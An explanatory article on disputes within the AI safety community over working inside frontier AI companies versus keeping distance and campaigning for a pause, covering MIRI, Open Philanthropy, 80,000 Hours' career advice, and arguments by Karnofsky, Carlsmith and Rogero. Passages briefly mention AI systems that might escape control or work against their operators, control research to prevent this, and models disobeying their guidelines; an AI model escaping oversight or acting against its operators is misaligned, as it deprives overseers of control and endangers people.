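# Disagreements within the AI safety community over working with AI companies and campaigning for a pause

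## Who the disputants are and what they disagree about

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, policy staff, funders, campaigners and forum writers who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers advice organisation, estimates that only a few thousand people work on the problem. Many of them came to it through effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning, or through the overlapping rationalist movement, which grew up around online essays on how to think clearly. Most of them worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. They doubt that anyone yet knows how to align such a system, meaning how to make it reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, and they fear that a misaligned one could kill everyone or leave humanity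 without control of its future.

People who accept all of that still disagree, sometimes bitterly, about the frontier AI companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the few other firms that train the most capable models (many writers call them "labs"). Some want to work with or inside the companies, and others want to keep their distance. Some campaign openly for a halt to frontier AI development, while others press for smaller or conditional measures, such as compulsory testing or a promise to stop at a stated danger point. A person can hold more than one of these positions, which makes the dispute hard to follow from outside.

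### The organisations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, is the oldest of the main organisations. According to MIRI's own history, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders set it up in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky had decided that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem in its own right, and the institute turned to that instead. His essays led to LessWrong, the forum where much of the community still argues. By 2020 MIRI's leaders had grown pessimistic that their research would succeed in time, and in 2023 they shifted much of their effort to addressing the public and politicians. MIRI now wants AI development stopped altogether until someone has solved alignment.

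Most of the field's money comes from donors with ties to EA. The best known is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which mainly distributes the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving (2025) dates its AI safety work to 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and the training of new people, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. 80,000 Hours, which considers itself part of the EA ecosystem, supplies the field with people. It runs a job board and a podcast, gives one-to-one advice, and introduces promising candidates to employers.

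METR runs evaluations, which are tests of what a frontier model can do and how dangerous it might be. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. METR's founder and several of its researchers also came from frontier companies, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, a news outlet that Coefficient Giving funds. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), in San Francisco, does research, trains newcomers and advocates safety standards. A profile by Schmidt Sciences lists its director, Dan Hendrycks, as an adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and in June 2026 CAIS hired its new president from xAI.

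Three other bodies exist mainly to change policy. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which the physicist Max Tegmark and others founded in 2014, lobbies governments and organises open letters, including a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold to start PauseAI, a protest movement, in Utrecht in May 2023. PauseAI's *About Us* says it first demonstrated outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels and by June 2025 had held its largest protest yet, outside Google DeepMind's office in London. ControlAI approaches legislators more directly. Its staff seek meetings with individual lawmakers to warn them that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and its *About Us* mentions draft bills for Britain and the United States.

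### How the community became entangled with the companies

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, compared AI safety to an imagined "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmental activists all went to the same parties. He wrote that researchers moved easily between safety research and capabilities research, which makes models more powerful, and that two of the biggest safety teams were inside the two biggest capabilities companies.

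Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence and was an early advocate of AI safety. Alexander guesses, in what he labels as speculation, that DeepMind's founders hoped to gather the best talent in one place under careful leaders, who could then take their time checking their work. That plan depended on having no serious rival, but OpenAI, which launched in 2015 as a non-profit to build safe AI and spread its benefits widely, became one. The people most worried about AI had thus helped to set off what they call race dynamics, the pressure on rival companies or states to move faster and take more risk than any of them would choose alone.

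In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to OpenAI of $30 million, at $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, was to join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance there jointly with one other member. OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this larger proposal. In *OpenAI general support* (2017), Open Philanthropy explained that it expected the main benefit to come from the partnership, not the money. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would quite likely have far more influence over events than any organisation that only worked on reducing risk. It set itself questions for later review, including whether its involvement had changed anything OpenAI did.

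The same document disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Objections came within weeks. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money was not important to OpenAI, then OpenAI must be getting something else, namely the standing that came with a leading safety funder's endorsement. For comparison, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years that October, an eighth as much. A more common but weaker complaint is that the grant helped create OpenAI. A contributor to a later forum thread, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board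 seat*, called that a misunderstanding. The timing supports the contributor, since OpenAI was already more than a year old when the grant was made and had other sources of revenue.

In 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei and several others who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, which they presented as the more safety-conscious of the two companies. According to Alexander, most of the $580 million it raised the following year came from rationalists and effective altruists whom that pitch had convinced. The community had now helped start all three of the leading companies, each time partly on grounds of safety, and two of them had entered a field that already had a safety-minded developer.

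Even insiders disagree about this record. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Five thought the existence of the three companies was probably bad, and three complained that the community was too cozy with them. These figures are minimums, since McLean did not raise every topic with everyone. He also found nobody from MIRI available to talk, so the sample probably underrepresents the companies' harshest critics.

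Critics fear capture, the loss of independent judgement through money, jobs, access or friendship. Transformer reports that almost every safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area has close friends, colleagues or lovers who work in the same office or at a frontier company, although the people it interviewed generally thought that everyone handled these conflicts of interest in good faith. Critics also accuse the companies of safetywashing, or presenting work or commitments as safety measures when they do little to reduce risk. As Transformer describes it, executives warn that the technology could be catastrophic, then argue that this is why they, the responsible ones, must build it first.

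### ChatGPT and the two public statements of 2023

Before ChatGPT, most of the community made no attempt to slow the companies down, and Alexander's readers asked him why more often than they asked him anything else about AI safety. The question became much harder to put off after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, because money poured into capabilities research and politicians and newspapers began to pay attention. Akash later shared, in a forum post, a later essay by Alexander that compared OpenAI with ExxonMobil. One commenter on the post, a former climate activist who had once organised a protest outside Exxon's offices, wrote that the AI safety community had "created the AGI race" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches humans in all areas). Another wanted effective altruists to set aside their ties to the industry and treat the companies as the real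 threat.

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published an open letter calling on all AI developers to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most eminent researchers in AI, signed it, as did Elon Musk. Yudkowsky did not, because he thought its demands were too weak. None of the leading companies paused, but researchers in the community who thought the companies were going too fast now had to decide whether to publicly support a specific demand. Supporters also hoped the letter would shift the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians and the public regard as respectable.

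Two months later CAIS published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the company heads did sign. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic joined Bengio and Russell, who had recently asked them to stop. The campaigners Barten and Meindertsma, who founded PauseAI, cited the statement as proof that the danger was now widely recognised, and noted that the UN Secretary-General and the British prime minister had echoed it. Such a range of people could sign because the statement named no remedy. It remains the best evidence that the parties share a premise, but it is weak evidence of any further agreement, since a "global priority" can mean a treaty to one signatory and a larger safety team to another.

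### What people mean by a pause

Arguments about "a pause" easily become confused because the word covers at least three proposals. In a unilateral pause, one company or country stops while others continue. In a coordinated pause, all leading developers stop together under an agreement, a law or a treaty. A conditional pause is a commitment to stop only if a stated danger threshold is reached before adequate safeguards exist.

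The March 2023 letter asked for a coordinated pause with a minimum length. MIRI and PauseAI also want a coordinated pause, but with no end date. PauseAI would keep it in place until developers can prove their systems are safe and under democratic control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team, contains a draft treaty that would halt dangerous advances in capability while leaving today's safe applications in use.

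Conditional pauses appear mainly in responsible scaling policies (RSPs), in which a company sets out the safeguards it must have as its models become more capable. The name is Anthropic's, and Anthropic published the first RSP in September 2023. An RSP can include a conditional pause, but the company writes the thresholds and judges whether it has met them. Defenders of RSPs therefore have some grounds for saying that they favour pausing, and campaigners have equal grounds for replying that nobody has paused.

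### Two questions that people run together

Tegmark has sorted the community into those who would race to superintelligence safely and those who would not race at all. Whether to cooperate with the companies and whether to back a specific public demand, such as a pause, are separate questions. Working with the companies and opposing a halt often go together, as any split into two camps suggests, but people have also combined the answers in other ways.

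Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, prefers conditional commitments to a general halt. In his interview with McLean, he criticized Conjecture, a London AI safety company, for opposing proposals he considered sensible, such as responsible scaling policies (RSPs), because they did not go far enough. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, campaigns for a pause instead and opposes working inside the companies. She condemned the hope of solving alignment through "elite shady back-room deals", by which she meant such things as getting safety-minded people into powerful positions at the companies.

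Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of FLI, is an exception. He invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, but in 2023 he signed the letter asking such companies to stop. Hassabis has gone some way in the same direction from inside DeepMind. He has said that as superintelligence came closer, the best course might be to pause and analyse the systems in minute detail. His position is much weaker than Tallinn's because it leaves the timing of a pause to be decided later and does not say who would decide.

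The remaining combination, keeping a distance from the companies without calling for a pause, is the hardest to find examples of. Adam Gleave, who founded the research non-profit FAR.AI, comes fairly close. He told McLean that the field needs more voices independent of corporate interests and that people in it should not be scared to criticise companies that do too little for safety. He asked for more testing, independent audits and a rule against deploying systems that fail safety criteria. His call for independence falls some way short of a boycott, though. Nora Belrose, a researcher who worked outside the frontier companies, opposed a pause outright, but her argument did not depend on keeping away from them. This position is probably rare because people who think the companies too dangerous to help usually want them stopped as well.

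## The case for working with and inside AI companies

People who defend working with AI companies rarely defend everything the companies do. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025. In an interview that July with Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, he rated how well humanity was handling advanced AI as "probably pretty close to a 0" on a scale of 0 to 10. He also argued that for many people, a job at a company like Anthropic is the best way to improve the odds of a good outcome. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and said he was not a neutral party.

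The case consists of several arguments, and each depends on a different assumption. Someone can reject the argument about racing, for example, and still think alignment researchers should take jobs at OpenAI.

### Access to the most capable models

Safety researchers want to study the strongest models because those are closest to the systems they fear. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, a career review that 80,000 Hours published in 2023 and has since revised, lists several things employees may get that outsiders may not, including stronger models, more computing power, better experimental infrastructure, more information and stronger collaborators. People who write a company's safety procedures also benefit from working near the staff who will have to follow them.

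This advantage could grow. Ajeya Cotra wrote an influential report on AI timelines at Open Philanthropy. According to the published summary of her interview with Wiblin, she said that essentially every frontier company plans to make superintelligence safe by shifting much of its AI labour from making models more powerful to protective work once AI begins to automate AI research. Karnofsky thinks that even a few months of this could yield millions of person-years of research. If so, much of the most important safety work would happen inside a few companies over a short period, and anyone who wanted to influence it would need to be there already.

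These arguments assume that safety staff will get models and computing power when other teams want them too. OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its computing power to its superalignment team, which worked on aligning superintelligence. Several senior members left in spring 2024, reportedly in part because the team had not received the promised computing power, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. Access also matters less to researchers whose work does not need the newest model.

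### Getting the companies to use safety methods

A safety technique protects nobody until the people who train and run the models adopt it. Shlegeris (2025) works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that might be working against their operators. His *Ten people on the inside* describes a hypothetical company in a great hurry, whose leaders pay lip service to AI risk and where ten employees are seriously worried about misalignment. The ten have some freedom to build what they like but very little political capital, so they have to make it easier for the company to tolerate them than to fire them. Their measures must use few resources and not get in the way of anyone else's work.

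Shlegeris thought ten such people could still substantially reduce the risk if they were thoughtful. They could collect evidence of danger, make it harder for an AI to escape, and do alignment research. He expected most people worried about AI to remain outside such a company, and wanted them to prepare research the ten could use there.

Readers with experience of large companies were less hopeful. One, who had worked at Google, said there are "approximately zero useful things" a safety team can do without making somebody's work harder, though he thought checking logs of internal AI use after the fact might be an exception. Shlegeris sometimes imagined the ten having 3% of the company's computing power; the same reader guessed 0.3%, but agreed that they could do useful work even with that. Another asked why a company in a rush would devote so much to a topic it did not care about. The disagreement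 is about whether any measures are both easy enough for an indifferent employer to accept and strong enough to matter.

Karnofsky is confident that many are. He compares AI safety to Open Philanthropy's campaigns for cage-free eggs, which he calls probably its most successful programme. Advocates asked grocers and fast-food chains for a pledge and sent a handful of protesters where necessary, and many companies agreed because the change was cheap. He put adherence to the pledges at about 50%, "maybe more". The comparison supports targeting companies as well as governments, but it gives less support to working for companies. The egg campaigners were outsiders who could embarrass a company without risking their jobs, and they already knew what they wanted it to do. Karnofsky says somebody still has to work out the AI equivalent of a cage-free egg, and he thinks a company that trains frontier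 models is well placed to do it.

### Who would take the job instead

Another common argument is that if careful people refuse these jobs, less careful people will take them. The standard reply is that an employee's effect is then only the difference between what they would do and what the next candidate would do. If one engineer would prevent ten security failures and the runner-up would prevent eight, hiring the first engineer prevents only two more.

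80,000 Hours finds the same reasoning weak when people use it to excuse harmful work by saying someone else would have done it anyway. A company that offers someone a job presumably expects that person to do it better than the runner-up, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talent, so an extra applicant adds to the total amount of work done rather than merely displacing someone. 80,000 Hours also sees a strong common-sense moral case against doing work you believe to be harmful, even if someone else would do it, and thinks replacement is usually too hard to model to matter much in a decision.

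A researcher who discounts the harm of speeding up AI because others would do it must also discount the good of safety work that others would do. The replacement argument is therefore strongest where the next candidate would not care about catastrophic risk at all. This probably means the more careless companies, which safety researchers are likely to find least attractive. In the discussion under Shlegeris's essay, one contributor made an exception for Anthropic because it already has many people who will try to introduce reasonable safety techniques, so one more adds much less.

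### Setting norms and informing governments

A company can also influence its competitors. Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy in 2023, and within about a year OpenAI had published its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind had published its Frontier Safety Framework. 80,000 Hours says Anthropic's policy seems to have influenced the other two. Karnofsky describes how recruitment can also spread better practices. If talented people prefer to work for a company with a reputation for responsibility, its rivals have to improve their practices to compete for staff.

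Governments may also learn from such a company. It can test its models for dangerous abilities, publish what it finds, and try out rules that regulators could later impose on everyone. Karnofsky says, though, that he sees no way to reach a low level of risk without government policy. 80,000 Hours had the impression that AI companies were instrumental in bringing about the American executive order on safe AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. 80,000 Hours also warns that policy staff at AI companies have a conflict of interest, because they are helping to write the rules for their own employer and its competitors.

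Most of these benefits require the company to stay at or near the frontier. Rivals have little reason to copy a firm that has fallen behind, and its tests reveal less about the most dangerous systems. The company therefore has to keep building more powerful models to have this influence, and 80,000 Hours calls the balance a tightrope. The argument assumes that better norms and information reduce risk more than the extra competition increases it. It also assumes that rivals copy the substance of a safety policy, not just its form. They fairly clearly copied the form, but a company that writes its own policy can also weaken it.

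### What happens if a careful company stops alone

Karnofsky told Wiblin that the prisoner's dilemma explains almost nothing about the AI race, though many people think of the race that way. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would prefer that all slow down, but each speeds up for fear of the others, so a company that races is part of the problem. Karnofsky said that too many of those involved in AI do not believe in the risks, or do not care about them, and would not slow down even if others did. He thinks that if Anthropic announced it was leaving the race, its competitors would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and could recruit more easily.

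Wiblin asked whether rivals might feel at least somewhat less pressure. Karnofsky replied with a more extreme case, in which everyone who thinks AI is very dangerous refused to have anything to do with AI companies. He would expect AI progress to slow slightly, mainly because fewer people would be working on it. He would welcome the slowdown itself, but he thinks the overall result would be bad because the people still building AI would be those least worried about it.

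Some decision theories tell people to act as they would want everyone who reasons like them to act, which might seem to require a careful company to stop. Karnofsky replies that his choice has little or no correlation with the choices of people who want to race, so stopping would not make them stop.

The argument depends on what other developers want and on whether a careful company at the frontier does more good than harm. Karnofsky supports it with his own impressions of the industry, which outsiders cannot easily check. Even if he is right, he has only answered the demand for a unilateral pause. MIRI and PauseAI want a coordinated pause, and Karnofsky agrees with them that real safety would require everyone to follow the same rules.

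### Alexander on losing allies

Scott Alexander made a related argument in his 2022 Astral Codex Ten essay *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, published months before ChatGPT. He argued that if people worried about AI treated the companies as environmentalists treat oil companies, shaming them would do most damage to "the companies most capable of feeling shame", which at the time were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought the lead would then pass to the firms just behind them, such as Facebook, whose leaders he believed cared less about safety. He asked readers whether they would rather OpenAI built superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048.

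He also thought the safety cause had a lot to lose by opposing the companies. They paid for safety teams that did good work, and gave those teams the latest models. Their leaders were listening to proposals such as a common policy on publishing dangerous results. AI safety also needs AI researchers, most of whom were then neutral or friendly. He feared that if the community tried to stop AI research, these researchers would come to see its members as Texas oilmen see environmentalists, as enemies of their way of life. He called the argument for turning against the companies "pretty slim".

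The comparison with oil fails in one important respect if Alexander is right about the race. Every barrel of oil left in the ground helps the climate a little, whoever owns it. With AI, he thinks a great deal depends on who builds it first, so slowing the most careful company can make things worse even if it delays the technology. Oil companies also have no special skill that would make burning oil harmless, whereas the people who build an AI may have to align it too. Alexander compared building and aligning AI to building aeroplanes and preventing them from crashing, though he called this only superficially plausible.

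In 2023, a reader of 80,000 Hours' review asked whether the organisation would next advise people to work for oil companies, or on the Manhattan Project after a calculation that the first atomic bomb had a 10% chance of igniting the atmosphere. 80,000 Hours replied that a careful AI project might greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe, which it did not think was true of an oil company, and that it was unclear whether advances in AI capabilities were good or bad overall. This reply will not persuade a critic who is sure that such advances are bad, because the two sides disagree about how dangerous the technology is, and an analogy cannot settle that.

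Alexander's conclusion also depends on the delay being short. He admitted that he had made up his dates, and that if the real choice were between 2030 and 2060, the extra thirty years might transform alignment research. He also assumed that companies would stop cooperating if the community became hostile, but gave no example of this happening. Companies have their own reasons to keep safety researchers. Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, pointed out in a comment on Koehler (2024), in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, that safer models are often more useful and more profitable. That makes a company less likely to close its safety team just because activists had been rude about it, although it might well stop sharing models with them. Part of Alexander's argument is also weaker now, because it relied on OpenAI being one of the careful companies, and he later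 compared OpenAI with ExxonMobil.

### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

80,000 Hours has been trying to turn these arguments into career advice since June 2023, when it published the first version of its review. Its verdict has always been "it's complicated", but its advice has become more cautious.

In the first version, 80,000 Hours said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety". It thought that advancing AI capabilities was probably harmful overall, but that many jobs that involved doing this, especially junior ones, would not be harmful and might even help. For people early in their careers, it expected the main benefit to be career capital, meaning skills, connections and credentials they could use later. It also listed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance and security as an advantage of working there.

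The staff decided to revise the review in May 2024. Arden Koehler announced the new version that August and said that events over the intervening year had made the staff more worried about these jobs. The revised text covers several of those events at OpenAI. The board had dismissed Sam Altman for alleged dishonesty and then failed to keep him out. The superalignment team had broken up. OpenAI had also used financial pressure to make departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it or reveal that the agreements existed, until a public outcry ended the practice.

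In the new version, 80,000 Hours distinguished more sharply between roles. It still recommended jobs in alignment research, information security, some governance work and safety policy design, and thought people in these jobs could reduce risk even if the company as a whole was making things worse. It now advised readers to avoid the "vast majority" of other jobs, unless they felt "awesome" about the company's leadership. These included scaling up models and improving their architecture, as well as sales, communications, human resources and operations. It no longer listed the chance to shape the company's culture as an advantage, but treated it as a possible bonus that "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to take a job.

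The current text has changed little since August 2024, with small updates such as a passage on OpenAI's attempts to end its non-profit's direct control. The page now links to two newer essays, one by Shlegeris, that both describe benefits of having safety-minded people inside the companies. 80,000 Hours relied on three surveys of people it considered experts, but it acknowledges that they disagree. It also discloses that Karnofsky co-founded its largest funder and that his wife owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI.

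Career capital is the most contested part of the advice. One anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours argued that a single extra capabilities researcher makes almost no difference, since around 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, while the experience could make that person far more useful to safety later. 80,000 Hours is wary of this reasoning but does not rule it out. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, rejects it. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that it is reasonable to take a real safety job at a company one has checked, but that building frontier models at OpenAI or DeepMind to gain experience is "indefensible and insane" for anyone who shares his view of the danger. He estimated that only hundreds of people, or perhaps the low thousands, directly advance the frontier in dangerous ways. If the number is 1,000, one more person matters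 six times as much as the anonymous adviser's figure implies.

The case for career capital also gets weaker as powerful AI gets closer, because people have less time to use what they learn. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, said in *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that he now gives career capital somewhat less weight. He would still plan at least five or ten years ahead, and reckons that if a year of training makes someone 20% more productive, the extra output makes up for that year in four or five years.

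For people who already work at the companies, the advice has become more urgent. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* (2026) says they have rare expertise and influence that "may disappear soon". It gives three examples from OpenAI. In one, current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. The other two are former employees Jade Leung, now chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* report. Their careers are better evidence that experience inside a company is valuable elsewhere than that employees can change the company.

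### Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined Anthropic in November 2025 after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he wrote about catastrophic risk from AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he explained his reasons in unusual detail and conceded much to his critics.

He was hired to help write the document that sets out how Claude, Anthropic's AI model, should think and behave. He acknowledged that most of the danger from misalignment probably comes from AIs that disobey such a document, which better wording would not fix. But he thought even an obedient AI could cause a catastrophe if its instructions were flawed, and that the document also matters for other risks, such as misuse by people seeking power. He also thought his background suited him to the work, and he wanted to see up close the industry he had been writing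 about.

Carlsmith believes that Anthropic is net positive in expectation, but is less sure of this than he would like. He thinks it is unusually likely to do useful things that only a frontier company can do, such as sharing alarming results from its own models, and that these outweigh its contribution to the AI race. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but adds that a fair comparison would have to include whatever Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, which makes the thought experiment much less informative than it first appears. He does not think Anthropic's net effect decides whether he should work there. An employee normally strengthens whatever direction the institution is already taking, but he thinks that particular people can do enough good in their own work to outweigh this, and that he knows some who do.

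He accepts several other objections at least in part. Anthropic may already employ too much of the community's talent, which encourages groupthink and makes people reluctant to criticise the company. He is "mostly just biting the bullet" on making this worse. He negotiated the right to publish on AI without the company's approval, except when writing about his work there, but he still expects informal pressure. Colleagues and shares in the company could distort his judgement, so he plans to keep in touch with people who disagree and to make sure he can afford to leave. He published the post partly so that nobody would mistake his new job for an endorsement of everything Anthropic does.

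Carlsmith describes the danger much as the campaigners do. He puts the probability that this technology destroys humanity's entire future in double digits, and thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic plays an important part in that. He thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser world would not allow any of them to try. Greg Colbourn commented that the post read as a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic. Carlsmith's position is consistent only if others really would build superintelligence anyway, which he says is the only viable justification for trying to develop it under present conditions. His case therefore depends on the same judgement about rival developers as Karnofsky's.

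Unlike many defenders of the companies, Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own and work on advocacy or on alignment research that it gives away. He wishes he were more confident that it would. Michael Dickens asked him what conditions would justify dropping out, since he had not named any in the post. Another commenter, Michaël Trazzi, asked whether investors would simply replace Dario Amodei with someone who would maximise profits. As Trazzi understood the position in November 2024, they could not do this directly, because a trust set up to protect Anthropic's mission controlled three of the five board seats. He thought, however, that a large enough majority of voting shareholders could change the trust and then replace the board.

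## The case for keeping a distance from AI companies

People who advise others to stay away from AI companies have different reasons. Some think that safety staff mostly help a company build its product faster. Some worry that safety staff improve their employer's reputation. Some argue that only companies that put profit first can afford to stay at the frontier, whatever their founders intended. Others think that salaries, shares, confidentiality agreements and friendships corrupt the people who take these jobs and silence many who do not.

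How much distance to keep depends on which argument for it is right. If safety work at a company merely speeds up the product, an alignment researcher can avoid this problem by working elsewhere, but if money and friendship corrupt people's judgement, researchers elsewhere have reason to worry too.

### Rogero's advice to engineers

Joe Rogero, who works on communications at MIRI, published *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* in June 2025. Several software engineers had asked him whether they should work at one, and his answer is always no. He says the main output of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind is research that makes models more powerful, and that none of them is on track to solve the hard parts of alignment. He expects most of the work their safety researchers do to help the companies build larger models or give them an excuse for doing so, though he does not expect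 the companies to force those researchers to work on capabilities.

Rogero's clearest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers developed it partly as a way to align AI, but it also made chatbots that companies could sell. Rogero suspects that other safety work could also help companies improve their products. A company that tests for a dangerous ability can also train its models to score higher on the test. Researchers who learn how a model works inside may discover how to make it more efficient, though this is still only a fear.

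Rogero wrote in a later comment that he supports many forms of alignment research and expects many of them to advance capabilities very little or not at all. But he objects to doing this research for an employer that will use whatever it can to build stronger models.

The rest of Rogero's post answers five reasons people give for taking the jobs, starting with the hope of making discoveries about alignment. He credits Anthropic and DeepMind with important work, including much of the world's research into how models work inside. But the companies put far more effort into making models stronger, and he doubts that one more researcher would change the odds much. A contract might also stop that researcher from sharing a discovery outside the company.

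A commenter asked how the leading companies would align an AI if they had no alignment researchers, and said that outsiders' work is wasted unless somebody inside can apply it. Rogero replied that if outsiders produced a complete and reliable method, a company's ordinary engineers could probably use it. That may be true of a complete method, but a technique that needs adjusting for each new model would be much harder to hand over.

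Another commenter accused him of selective fatalism, arguing that if a company has even a 20% chance of building an aligned superintelligence, a new employee who raises it to 20.01% has done something heroic. Someone else replied that non-profit researchers might have an 80% chance of solving the problem if given enough time. In that case, the new employee would do net harm if their work sped up AI enough to cut the non-profits' chance by more than 0.0025 percentage points.

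The calculation is correct if the two chances are independent and one success is enough. The employee's extra 0.01 points matter only in the 20% of cases where the non-profits fail, so they add 0.002 points to the overall chance of success. The non-profits' lost 0.0025 points matter only in the 80% of cases where the company fails, so they reduce it by the same amount. But the 80% is invented, and the calculation also assumes that the companies would use what the non-profits found. The first commenter thought that joining would be the better choice if the numbers were realistic. The commenter also complained that critics present their advice as common sense when it depends on the controversial belief that companies will fail at alignment where non-profits can succeed.

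These two then identified their underlying disagreement. The defender of the companies expected successful alignment to look like ordinary deep learning, with close attention to how training shapes a model's behaviour, while the critic thought the companies were only pretending to try. The critic also suspected that researchers believe in deep learning because it lets them take enjoyable, well-paid jobs without feeling guilty. The defender had heard a similar suspicion about theorists, who get to avoid a very competitive field, but neither suspicion bears on whether deep learning will work.

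Rogero has more sympathy for people who want to join a company so that they can sound the alarm, but he doubts that many newcomers could. He expects companies to reserve their most sensitive information for senior staff, some of whom already say in private that they would speak out. A whistleblower also gets only one chance, because even if the law prevents the company from firing them, it can still move them away from sensitive work. And there may be no single moment when the danger becomes obvious, so something that alarms an insider may not convince a politician.

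He is more skeptical that a new employee could steer a company. They would have to gain influence, avoid absorbing the company's outlook, push against its financial interests and survive the backlash. Many safety-minded people have already left OpenAI, some because they lacked support.

He flatly disagrees with 80,000 Hours about the value of gaining experience at AI companies. He says that anyone a frontier company would hire for machine learning research can probably do good research already, and that high turnover and scarce mentoring make the companies poor places to learn.

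The last reason is that a less careful person would otherwise take the job. Rogero replies that this assumes the applicant would build AI no better than the next candidate, would make it noticeably safer, and has nothing more useful to do in policy. He grants that the first assumption may be true, though he would not want humanity's future to depend on his "not being too good" at his job. He also says that dismissing a global halt as impossible is self-defeating.

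Rogero advises people to work on policy and technical governance instead, at organisations such as MIRI, RAND or a government AI institute. Engineers who want to use their existing skills might join METR or Redwood Research. His own employer is one of these organisations, so he has an interest in where talented people go. METR also tests the companies' models, so someone who follows his advice may still deal with the companies regularly.

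### The good name that safety staff lend

In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen (2024) shares the worry that safety research helps the companies' products. He also thinks engineers connect models to the outside world faster than anyone can find general methods of containing them. He fears competition will change what the companies ask of their staff, and as an example of competitive pressure he cites Anthropic's pitch to investors that it would build a model ten times as capable. He also repeats a third-hand rumour, which he says he could not confirm, that Google managers were making DeepMind's safety researchers spend part of their time on Gemini models.

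He adds to Rogero's case by arguing that a reputation for taking safety seriously makes it easier for a company to recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers. If so, a safety researcher can do harm even when the research is good and nobody uses it to build a stronger model.

A commenter replied that if a worried researcher turned the job down, the safetywashing would continue slightly less effectively. The commenter thought beliefs spread through a workplace, so a few worried people can make the whole company more worried. The commenter even recommended capabilities jobs, because colleagues can easily dismiss fears about AI from someone whose job is safety, but less easily from an engineer.

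Ellen answered that this treats the choice as an individual one. If 80,000 Hours and other EA organisations stopped recommending the jobs and explained why, he argued, a whole community would realise it might have to start restricting the companies. He would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" join the companies. He had been trying for some time to get 80,000 Hours to change its recommendations.

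### The dispute over the 80,000 Hours job board

80,000 Hours described the jobs on its board as "handpicked to help you tackle the world's most pressing problems". In May 2023 Ellen wrote to its staff to complain that the board listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety without a warning. Some of these jobs had little to do with safety, such as IT support at OpenAI and product management at Anthropic. He guessed that half or more of the applicants might not know much about the companies' history. 80,000 Hours removed one listing and referred him to its published articles.

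He made the complaint public in February 2024. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the first version of 80,000 Hours' career review, replied that a job at one of these companies could be the best career step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles", and that this was the main reason for listing them. Ellen pointed out that people could go straight from a listing to an application without seeing the review. He suggested linking each listing to the part of the review about reducing the harm.

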